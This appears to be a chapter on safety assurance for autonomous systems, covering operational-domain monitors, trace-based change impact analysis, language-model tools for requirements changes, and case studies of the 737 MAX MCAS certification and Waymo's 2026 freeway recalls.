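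A monitor could estimate how far to trust the system at each moment, rather than simply raise an alarm. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car that detects obstacles with a neural network. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, and trace the events and conditions that could lead to it. They then turn the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link.

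The network combines three sources of uncertainty: how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how much the detector's output varies when the software randomly switches off parts of it, and the current conditions. The conditions have numerical ranges, such as heavy rain starting at 0.77 cm an hour, the thickest fog reducing visibility to less than 60 m, and twilight beginning below 10.8 lux, which is close to the threshold in the York example. If the car detects rain, the network recalculates the confidence that the detector is working safely.

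This is a proof of concept, and experts supply many of the initial probabilities. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also derive limits automatically from simulated drives, but some of the resulting rules conflict. In certain light and visibility, one rule places any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is no more than 1.84. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would satisfy both rules. Engineers would need to check the confidence scores against how often the detector fails before relying on them.

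### The monitor's own limits

The Bayesian network can take account of rain only if the car detects it. Every monitor has this problem, because recognising the boundary is itself a capability that works better in some conditions than in others. It may also be weakest in the very conditions it has to recognise. Developers often exclude fog from an ODD because cameras work badly in it, but a monitor that uses the same camera may then fail to recognise the fog. SACE says a monitor should be independent of the components it checks, yet allows both to use the same inputs. That seems too lenient for recognising the boundary if the likely problem is in the inputs.

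A monitor that uses machine learning also needs some model of what is normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that such a model only approximates the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based landing assistance for aircraft, adds that the limits engineers set for the whole system may not match the limits of the data that matter to a learned component. For example, a monitor that checked only whether an aircraft was at a permitted height in permitted weather would not detect that its camera was showing a runway unlike any in the training images.

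Engineers can add a second monitor to check the first, but it will have limitations too. A more practical rule is to treat an uncertain or missing reading as if the vehicle were outside its domain. This makes the vehicle safer but less useful, and it doesn't help when a faulty monitor produces a wrong reading with high confidence. For some domain limits, engineers can avoid the problem by using strategies from Gyllenhammar and colleagues that don't rely on sensing the surroundings, such as a built-in top speed.

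Otherwise, the size of the usable domain depends partly on the quality of the monitor. If the airport fitted its shuttle with a cheaper rain sensor that could read 2 mm/h too low, θ would fall below zero. The shuttle could still drive safely in light rain, but it would have to stay off the road even in dry weather unless it had another way to tell that heavy rain wasn't coming.

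## How a change spreads

The cheaper rain sensor weakens one of the shuttle's abilities, which first shrinks its operational domain and then affects the timetable, the scenarios and the claims in the safety case. Change impact analysis means working out which requirements, analyses, tests and claims a proposed change affects, preferably before anyone makes it. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* that functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 mandate this analysis, and they cite a finding that nearly 65% of practitioners consider managing changes to requirements a significant challenge.

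### Where a change begins

Suppose the airport adds a stop beyond a roundabout, and the shuttle's ODD excludes roundabouts. The change begins in the domain. Analysts look for new hazardous scenarios, such as entering the roundabout while a cyclist is on it, and derive a requirement to give way, which may call for a sensor that sees further to the side. Test engineers then need to run trials at roundabouts, and the results are needed before anyone can claim that the shuttle is safe at every junction on its route. The old tests are still good evidence about the old roads, so most of the work is adding to what already exists.

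A change in a capability is more disruptive. If a supplier discontinues the shuttle's camera and the replacement has a slightly different lens, the roads and the scenarios stay the same, but every test with the old camera was run on a slightly different vehicle. Engineers have to revisit the speed limits and tests that depend on the camera, and also check that the new camera can cope with the whole domain. An improvement needs the same check, because a retrained detector may do better on average but worse with wheelchairs.

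Sometimes only the scenarios change. For example, travellers might start riding motorised suitcases through the car parks. Analysts would add this to the list of scenarios and would have to look for decisions that could cause harm before they knew whether the design has to change. All the test results remain valid, but the new scenario casts doubt on the claim that developers had identified all the relevant scenarios. In SACE's pattern, the argument for the whole operating context depends partly on that claim.

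### Searching over trace links

Once engineers have recorded trace links between items, they can carry out the analysis as a search:

1. Start at the changed item.
2. Follow every link from it.
3. Review each item at the other end and decide whether it has to change.
4. If it does, follow its links too. If it doesn't, go no further along that path.
5. Stop when no changed item has unexplored links.

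A simpler version leaves out the decisions. *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (Novacek, Ahari and colleagues, 2017) collects every item on every path that leads away from the change. This is easy to automate but produces long lists. If each item links to five others, with no overlaps, three steps reach 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 items. If a reviewer finds at each step that only two items in five have to change, and the search continues only from those, it reaches 5 + 10 + 20 = 35.

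When engineers search for the effects of a change, they may review items that it doesn't affect, or miss an item that it does affect because nobody recorded the link. Needless reviews take time, but a missed item is harder to notice because the search appears complete. Novacek and colleagues give the example of a radar's range, which depends on the gain of its amplifier. They say that relationships like this are mostly unknown, so engineers may overlook the consequences of a change. Adding links wherever a dependence seems possible reduces this danger but causes more needless reviews.

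Available reports from industry suggest that companies have both problems. Novacek and colleagues cite an industrial case study by Borg and colleagues in which impact analysis was mostly manual. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of companies rely solely on word processors and spreadsheets for their requirements. They add that when models come from different tools, the links often point to a whole model instead of the affected element, so somebody has to read the model to find it.

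Safety cases are no easier to maintain. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite findings by Cârlan and colleagues that maintenance is largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that impact analyses tend to overstate the effects of a change. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose that after a change, software should label each claim in the safety case as valid, invalid or uncertain. Each claim would also carry an estimate of the cost of regenerating its evidence. A team could then rerun the low-cost automated proofs and reserve its experts for the difficult claims.

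So far, only the part for use during design exists. When the results of one kind of mathematical verification change, a plugin rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument. The plugin has been demonstrated on a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store. The labelling of claims is still a proposal.

### Letting the shuttle run at night

Suppose the first version of the airport shuttle's ODD permitted only daylight operation, and the airport now wants a night service on roads with street lights. This changes the lighting entry in the ODD. The search starts with the two capabilities and one scenario that have recorded links to that entry. These figures are again illustrative.

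| Item reviewed | Reached from | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects pedestrians | Lighting entry | Changed: 18 m under street lights, 40 m by day |
| LiDAR measures distances | Lighting entry | Unaffected: it supplies its own light |
| Scenario: a traveller crosses the road | Lighting entry | Changed: needs a night version with dark clothing |
| Speed limit on dry roads | Camera | Changed: 36 km/h at night, 40 km/h by day |
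| Speed limit in rain | Camera | Unaffected: still 25 km/h |
| Hazardous scenario: shuttle keeps its speed while a traveller is crossing | Crossing scenario | Changed: the camera may miss a person in dark clothing |
| Braking test with a pedestrian dummy | Dry speed limit, hazardous scenario | Changed: engineers must repeat it at night |
| Safety claim: the shuttle stops for people who are crossing | Braking test | Changed: uncertain until the night tests are complete |

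The speed limits follow from the stopping-distance formula. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 21 m to stop from 40 km/h, which is more than the camera's 18 m range at night. It needs 17.5 m to stop from 36 km/h. On a wet road, where braking falls to 2 m/s², it needs 15.5 m to stop from 25 km/h, so the wet-weather limit can stay as it is if light rain doesn't cut the camera's range at night below 15.5 m.

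The engineers reviewed eight items and found two of them unaffected. Because they stopped at the LiDAR, they did not have to review the shuttle's minimum distance from the vehicle in front, which is linked only from the LiDAR.

But they missed the effect on cleaning. A cleaner wipes the shuttle's sensor covers every night while it is parked, and a night service takes away the time for this. Nobody had recorded a link between the lighting entry and the cleaning rota, because the person who wrote the entry was thinking about light. After a few days of continuous service, dirt on the camera could reduce the 18 m on which the new speed limit depends.

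The missing link also makes one of the reviews wrong. The engineer who marked the LiDAR "unaffected" was right that darkness does not affect it, but a dirty cover can weaken its laser too. The engineers should have continued the search to the minimum following distance, which they thought they could skip.

They described the change too narrowly, which is part of the problem. A night service changes the hours of operation as well as the light. York's operational domain model can record times and durations, so a search could also have started there, but it would still have needed a link to the cleaning rota. Osborne and Hawkins's reassessment rule doesn't depend on links, but it would reveal the problem only if somebody regarded cleaning as part of the context. A note explaining why the cleaner comes at night might have encouraged that.

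### Comparing an old domain with a new one

A change is harder to trace when a company moves a vehicle somewhere new than when it makes a small addition, such as night driving, in a familiar place, because the old links lead to items that may not exist in the new location. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research, and concluded that engineers need methods for managing changes to an ODD but lack them. They also concluded that no single description of an ODD can serve every purpose engineers have for one.

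Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, has developed its own method. Its paper *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes three uses for the method. A company may want to expand a small ODD gradually, take a vehicle from Japan to Europe, or send a warehouse transport vehicle on public roads to another warehouse nearby. The third use also brings in different regulations, because machinery rules apply in the warehouse and road rules apply outside it.

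The method is based on a metamodel, which specifies the kinds of items and links that a model may contain. This metamodel links elements of the surroundings to safety requirements. The institute's modelling tool, safeTbox, can also link those elements to events in a fault analysis or to situations in a hazard analysis. To exchange this information, the method uses an existing format that *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023) presents as a way for companies along a supply chain to share safety data without using the same tools.

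To compare two domains, engineers assign their elements to shared abstract concepts, which the institute bases on the six-layer PEGASUS model. In the warehouse example, the concept "Humans at Risk" could cover workers in the old domain and pedestrians and cyclists in the new one. A requirement to stop for workers would then need review when pedestrians appear, even though the two models share no terms. A program searches the links and lists the elements and requirements that need attention.

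Engineers can use the shared concept to find the old requirement, but they still have to check whether it is good enough outside the warehouse. Warehouse workers are adults who probably know how the vehicle behaves, while the pedestrians outside include small children. Elements with no counterpart in the warehouse, such as traffic lights, need a new analysis.

Fraunhofer IESE reports that it tested and refined its approaches in publicly funded projects and with customers in the automotive and machinery industries. The article also advertises the institute's services. The idea of shared concepts is sensible, but the article gives no measurements of how well it works, such as figures for missed effects, needless reviews or hours saved.

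### The likelihood that a change will spread

An ordinary trace link only records that one item may affect another. According to the summary in *LOGIC* (Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), Clarkson and colleagues numerically modelled both the likelihood that a change will spread from one component to another and the consequences if it does.

A simplified calculation shows what the numbers add. Suppose a new camera has a 50% chance of requiring a new computer, which in turn has a 40% chance of requiring a larger cooling system. The chance along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The camera might also require a new power supply, and a second path through that component has a chance of 0.3. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a new cooling system is

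P = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.44

Together, the two paths give a 44% chance of a redesign, though neither seems alarming by itself. If a new cooling system costs €50,000, the expected cost is €22,000, which a manager can compare with the cost of keeping the old camera.

Ranking effects in this way should reduce needless reviews, since engineers can start with the likely and expensive effects. Using the ranking to decide what to leave out is riskier, because an unlikely effect that could kill somebody still needs a review. An estimate of zero would leave an effect unreviewed, just as a missing link would. The ranking also depends on somebody supplying the estimates, and nobody would have supplied one for the cleaning rota.

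### Tests of language models

Language models might find connections that nobody recorded, because they can read the requirements. Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, using 192 requirements from a satellite communication system. They first compared five models and 64 versions of the instructions on other changes, including some to a mobile phone service with 72 requirements, and chose GPT-4o. They then tested it on 11 new changes to the satellite system, which together affected 33 requirements.

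The ProReFiCIA program gives the model the whole list of requirements and a description of the change. It then has the model recheck the requirements it didn't select, because models tend to miss items in the middle of a long list. Finally, the program ranks the selected requirements and removes the doubtful ones.

| Method | Affected requirements found, of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One look at the full list | 23 | 9 |
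| With a second look | 28 | 49 |
| With a second look and a filter | 28 | 30 |
| The same, with extracts from Wikipedia | 30 | 35 |
| Each requirement separately, no filter | 33 | 252 |
| Similarity of meaning, cut off at the largest gap | 15 | 32 |

Etezadi and colleagues emphasise how little reading the filtered version requires. It finds 85.7% of the affected requirements on average, while an engineer reads about 3% of the list. For a safety-critical system, though, the method with no misses deserves more attention. They report that an engineer using it must read 35.9% of the requirements, but their own counts give 13.5%, or about 26 requirements per change, compared with five for the filtered version. Reading 21 more requirements seems worthwhile to find all the affected ones. However, the numbers are small, and the difference in misses falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical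 significance.

When one change cited a guideline on electromagnetic compatibility, the model missed requirements about environmental conditions such as temperature and humidity because they didn't mention the guideline. It found them once the Wikipedia extracts explained the term. It also wrongly flagged requirements that shared vocabulary with the change but didn't depend on it. A model reading the shuttle's documents might connect "night" with "street lights" but miss the cleaning rota, unless the rota said when the cleaner came.

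Shoaib and colleagues studied the earlier step of deciding where the search should start. A new revision of an aircraft's wiring may contain dozens of changes, but an engineer's request concerns only one or two. Their benchmark, LOGIC, has 168 invented cases. In 144 of them, a model must select the right changes from a list of 4, 16 or 64. In the other 24, it should decline because the request is ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or unrelated to anything on the list. Ordinary software then follows the links from the selected changes.

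They tested three small models that can run on local computers: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms. On 96 cases in which the request contained a recognisable name or value, simple text matching scored 1.00 and the models scored between 0.66 and 0.78. On 12 requests that described a part only through its connections to other parts, text matching scored zero and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The models did much worse on longer lists. On the 96 ordinary cases, Qwen's score fell from 1.00 with four changes to 0.51 with 64.

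The models also often answered requests they should have declined. Qwen declined 10 of these 24 requests, and the other two models declined none. Shoaib and colleagues then added a rule that cancelled a model's answer if nothing in the request uniquely matched any change it had selected. With the rule, all three systems correctly declined 16 of the 24, but their refusal rate on requests that did have an answer rose by 16 to 27 percentage points. The rule also failed to block four of the six contradictory requests.

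Following the links caused less trouble. When the graph grew from about 1,000 items to 100,000, Llama's score for finding the affected items fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. But the benchmark's graphs contain every link that its answers require, while real graphs have gaps whose effect LOGIC can't measure, so choosing the starting point may not be the harder problem in practice. All the models in both studies are well behind current ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. The difficulty with unrecorded dependencies may last longer, because a model can't infer them from documents that never mention them.

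A third approach is to record the links while creating the design. In Wei and colleagues' system, RADIANT, an engineer writes the requirements, and language models generate the system models and link each requirement to the elements they create for it. The links are precise enough for software to open the right model and find the affected element. Wei and colleagues tried the system on an autonomous underwater vehicle and describe its impact analysis as exact. However, the analysis can follow only recorded links, so it won't reach cleaning if no requirement mentions it.

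### Changes after approval

Under UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, developers keep the safety case up to date throughout the product's life, so a change to the vehicle or its surroundings means revisiting the argument. Some changes also have to go to an outside authority. Under the UN's lane-keeping regulation, as is usual for UN vehicle approvals, a manufacturer that modifies an approved type must notify the authority that approved it. The authority then decides whether to extend the approval and whether it needs further tests.

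An authority can make that decision well only if the manufacturer has described the change and its effects correctly. Several official investigations found that Boeing had not done so for the 737 MAX.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, or stabilizer. It activated when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had pilots, so it wasn't autonomous like the shuttle, but MCAS acted without a command from them.

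Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed flight. Without such a system, the aircraft risked failing the rules on handling at high speed, according to observations from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), as reproduced in the forum thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and civil aviation authorities. During the flight programme, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable with only the existing trim system.

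Boeing widened MCAS's domain to include slower flight and expanded its capability at the same time. A tail surface has less effect at lower speeds, so MCAS needed to move it further, and Boeing raised the limit on that movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. This also changed the scenarios, because an unwanted nose-down command could now be much larger and could occur in ordinary slow flight.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, covers the first of the two crashes, in which a Lion Air 737 MAX went down on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The higher limit let MCAS move the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified, according to a passage quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2019). Boeing's hazard analysis had classed unintended movement by MCAS as "Major" in the normal range of flight. AirInsight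 quotes KNKT's conclusion that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. KNKT held that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy.

The assumptions about pilots were out of date as well. As MCAS gained authority, "the design assumptions were not adequately reviewed, updated, or validated", according to the panel (*Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall*, Claims Journal, 2019). Nobody had evaluated how the changes might affect the flight deck or kept the safety assessments up to date. The panel also recommended that the FAA check whether the aircraft stalls in an unsafe way without MCAS and its associated systems (*FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, Lincoln Daily News). The NTSB, the US accident investigator, made recommendations about Boeing's assumptions on how pilots would recognise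 and respond to a failure. Boeing had used these assumptions in its hazard assessments, including the one for MCAS.

According to AIN (2020), the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA on the modifications, including the greater power to lower the nose. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the modifications, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

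This case differs from the shuttle's cleaning rota, where nobody had noticed the dependency. The original assessment gave a figure for stabilizer movement, so anyone who compared it with the new limit could have seen that the figure was wrong. A trace link between the two would have made the comparison easier, but somebody would still have had to recognize that the change called for one. KNKT also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, the pilots and a component supplier, so the outdated assessments were one cause among several.

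The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from an earlier model. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them, so the FAA "did not focus on the system during certification reviews", according to a passage of the audit quoted by The Columbian.

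## A domain enlarged and withdrawn: Waymo on freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, widened the domain of entire driverless cars, whereas Boeing had widened the domain of one function in a piloted aircraft. Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later, after its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes, it stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the United States.

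The most detailed accounts of what went wrong are recall reports that Waymo wrote and the road safety agency NHTSA published, so the counts and causes in them come from the company.

### A new type of road

Freeway rides started in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. By November 2026 they were also available in Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that these were five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Other accounts give the total as 15 cities.

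A Waymo spokesperson said the cars had driven on California highways for years before the public rides began (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also runs trials on closed courses and tests in phases on public roads before it expands. Years of driving are good evidence about ordinary traffic but weaker evidence about closed lanes if a specialist was at the wheel, because the specialist would normally take over before the car went wrong. Engineers would then have to work out, for example in simulation, what the car would have done alone.

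A freeway is in some ways simpler than a city street, with no crossings and few people on foot, but its higher speeds require a car to detect hazards from farther away. Suppose a car can recognise a line of cones from 50 m away. With the reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s² used earlier, it can stop in time from 25 mph, which takes about 21 m, but not from 65 mph, which takes about 120 m.

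When Waymo added freeways to its domain, it also added scenarios that its cars had to be able to handle, such as a closed ramp, a coned-off lane at high speed and a police car holding back traffic.

### Three days in spring

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

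That May, one robotaxi sped through a construction zone with a couple on board and police in pursuit, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* states that no injuries were reported in the April and May events.

The list may be incomplete, since Waymo says the committee considered "these and other events". The 13 entries were also not independent failures, because cars running the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same closure. This may be why all 13 fell on three days. An estimate of how often the software fails to handle a closure should therefore count closures as well as cars, although seven cars entering a closure put construction workers at more risk than one.

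The Phoenix cars failed at the understanding step of the four-step cycle because they did not recognise the signs. Waymo says the cars in the Bay Area events failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second would be a fault in deciding. Moving away from a hazard is usually sensible, but not if the free space is behind a row of cones.

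That second cause would explain why the April measures did not prevent the May events. Better information about closures does little for a car that has already detected the cones but ranks another hazard above them. Waymo does not say so, but the car's readiness to change lanes may have been an adaptation to freeways, where stopping is more dangerous than in a city. If so, an ability added for one new scenario caused harm in another.

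### The June recall

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system. Waymo told NHTSA that its other vehicles were not capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns all the recalled cars and could update the software itself, so none had to visit a garage. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reported that the cars would avoid highways in the meantime.

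Waymo described the changes in the left-hand column below. The other two columns are an interpretation.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Description it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise freeway construction zones better | Cars missed signs or cones | Capability |
| Give construction zones priority over other hazards | Cars drove between cones to avoid something else | Capability |
| Slow down when the car may be in a construction zone | Cars drove at speed near workers | Capability |
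| Respond better to emergency vehicles when the car may be in such a zone | Police could not easily stop a car | Capability |
| Identify pre-planned construction zones in advance | Cars used closed ramps | Domain, if cars then avoid the zone |
| Let remote staff assist more after a car enters a zone | Cars kept going once inside | Division of tasks between people and automation |

Some of these changes need their own analysis. A car that gives cones more weight may stay behind a hazard it would previously have avoided. A car that slows whenever it might be in a construction zone will sometimes slow on an open freeway, with fast traffic behind it.

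In the report that Waymo filed with NHTSA on 17 June, newly produced vehicles "operate using the latest scope of operation", but in the amended version of 2 July they "receive the latest software release". Waymo's remedy first protected people by narrowing the domain, and later relied mainly on better capabilities to widen it again.

Waymo began updating cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. Its report explains what the company changed but not why it believed the changes were sufficient. It gives no count of construction zones that the updated cars had handled correctly, on the road or in simulation, and no pass mark. It also omits Waymo's internal ODD and its safety case for freeways.

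Waymo may have had strong evidence that it did not publish, but it could not have gathered much of it through ordinary driving in the nine days between the first update and the return. The first event on Waymo's list came about five months after the public rides began, so even a long period without one had been a poor guide to whether one would occur later.

### Eleven more entries

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (federal recall report, quoted by Wilkins). Three days later, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

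It is difficult to say how much the June remedy helped, because the recall reports give neither the freeway mileage nor the number of closures the cars handled correctly. If the cars drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn as in the spring, the same number of incidents would mean a rate one-third as high. But the new incidents do show that the remedy had not made the cars reliable at recognising and avoiding closed lanes.

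The vehicles had changed too. The June recall left out Waymo's sixth-generation system, but the autumn recall covered both generations, which Wilkins links to the incidents. Waymo had apparently extended driverless freeway operation to the newer system between the two recalls. If so, it had changed the capability description by adding a vehicle with different sensors while it was still learning how the older one coped with closures.

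The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car met a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that during a traffic break a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, perhaps so that a crew can remove debris. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

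A traffic break has no cones or closure signs, and the closed part of the road moves with the patrol car, so a map of roadworks made in advance would not show it. According to Waymo, its June improvement to the car's response to emergency vehicles applies only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it would not necessarily help on an open freeway. Hogan was also confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

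Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a spokesperson cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones. He said the latest incidents had followed restrictions and corrective actions after the events of 18 May. The regulator based its order partly on the failure of those earlier measures.

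By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway service in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers reported on 30 November that each recall appeared to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

### What leaving the freeways achieved

The closed-lane recall had no final remedy at the end of November. As an interim remedy, Waymo removed freeways from its service. This worked immediately and did not require engineers to know why the cars had failed. A passenger car that never joins a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if it recognises cones poorly. The change narrowed the domain and the scenarios, so the existing capabilities no longer had to handle closed freeway lanes.

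The restriction is meant to be temporary, like the reduced operating domain of a robot with a failed camera. The robot can return to its full domain when its camera works again, but Waymo's cars had lacked the ability from the start, so Waymo has to develop it. The DMV's order will remain in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Paoletto's list of what the cars must handle safely before freeway service can resume includes construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.

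Narrowing the domain also has drawbacks. Some trips will take longer, and cars that would have used the freeway now meet more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo may be exchanging a risk it handles badly for others it handles well, which would be an improvement, but the total risk falls by less than the freeways contributed. Waymo also stops gaining experience of driverless freeway travel. It plans to continue highway tests with a specialist in the car, but would have to run them outside California while the order bars testing there.

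The new boundary creates a new scenario. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. It can follow the officer's directions and leave its domain, or stay inside its domain and block the diversion. A change impact analysis that treated the restriction only as removing scenarios would miss this one.

### Floods and hand signals

Waymo had already reduced its operational domain as an interim remedy in the spring. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car's world model included the danger, so the failure was in the decision to drive on. This matches the option in the York table for an office robot of continuing more slowly towards a detected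 object.

That recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. This was a narrower restriction than abandoning a whole type of road, since the same street could remain available in dry weather.

The change of scope was also less certain to work, because weather and location only indicate where flooding is likely. A burst water main can flood a road on a sunny day. If a car did reach deep water, it might still slow down and drive in, because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy for that behaviour. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, recorded the change of scope as an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the full one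 in an amended report.

The recall over hand signals is different because no convenient restriction would remove the scenario. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

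If the obstruction hid the officer from the car's sensors, the error resembles the case of the pedestrian behind a parked van, except that the car had already detected the officer. The car therefore needs to remember the officer's last instruction and decide when that instruction has expired. Otherwise it could keep waiting at the junction long after the officer has left.

Police may direct traffic by hand at any junction after a power cut or during a large event, so leaving freeways does not address this scenario. Excluding every junction where it could occur would rule out almost the whole city. Waymo therefore had to improve its vehicles' ability to handle it, and completed that update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

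However, a completed update may not fix the problem. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents. It says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and describes the recalls as standard steps in improving its technology as it moves into more complex environments.

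The absence of collisions is reassuring, but 11 entries are too few to rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a collision in almost one entry in four. This calculation, the same one used for unlisted scenarios, assumes that the entries are independent, but three of them involved the same closure.

The overall crash record is evidence of the cars' average safety, which can be high even if they are dangerous in freeway construction zones. Suppose these zones make up 0.1% of the cars' driving, and a serious crash is 100 times as likely there as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would rise by only about 10%. A fleet that would otherwise have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would still have about 94.5% fewer. Waymo can therefore be right about its average while the DMV is right about the construction zones. Construction workers are the most exposed to the risk in those zones, and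 they did not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

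## How much old evidence still counts after a change

Waymo's good average hid a poor record in freeway construction zones. Averages can also mislead when a company moves a vehicle somewhere new or when the weather changes. Engineers use change impact analysis to identify the safety claims that a change affects. They then have to decide how strongly the distance driven before the change still supports those claims.

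### The failure-free bound

The 3/n calculation for scenarios missing from a list also works for distance driven without a failure, which is any event the engineers want to rule out, such as a crash. If a vehicle has driven n kilometres without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n per kilometre. After 30 million failure-free kilometres, for example, the limit is one failure per 10 million kilometres.

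Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this kind of reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, to show how much driving a safety claim could require. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A company would need 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car is at least as safe as those drivers.

With distances this long, a company has good reason to want to count every kilometre its cars have driven. But the bound assumes that every kilometre carries the same, independent chance of failure, so the vehicle, its software and the mix of conditions must stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that companies update their cars and send them to new places while still collecting the data.

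### The same ODD with more rain

Consider a car whose ODD permits both dry and wet roads. It fails once in 10 million km on dry roads and twice in 1 million km on wet ones, so a wet kilometre is 20 times as dangerous. If 5% of its driving is on wet roads, the number of failures per 10 million km is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

If the share of wet driving rises to 30%, the number becomes

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 6.7

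The failure rate is now about 3.4 times as high, although neither the car nor its ODD has changed. As Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, an ODD doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, so engineers can't just add the old and new distances together. Adding a million kilometres in a dry city to a million in a wet one would give two million kilometres in a mix of weather that neither city has.

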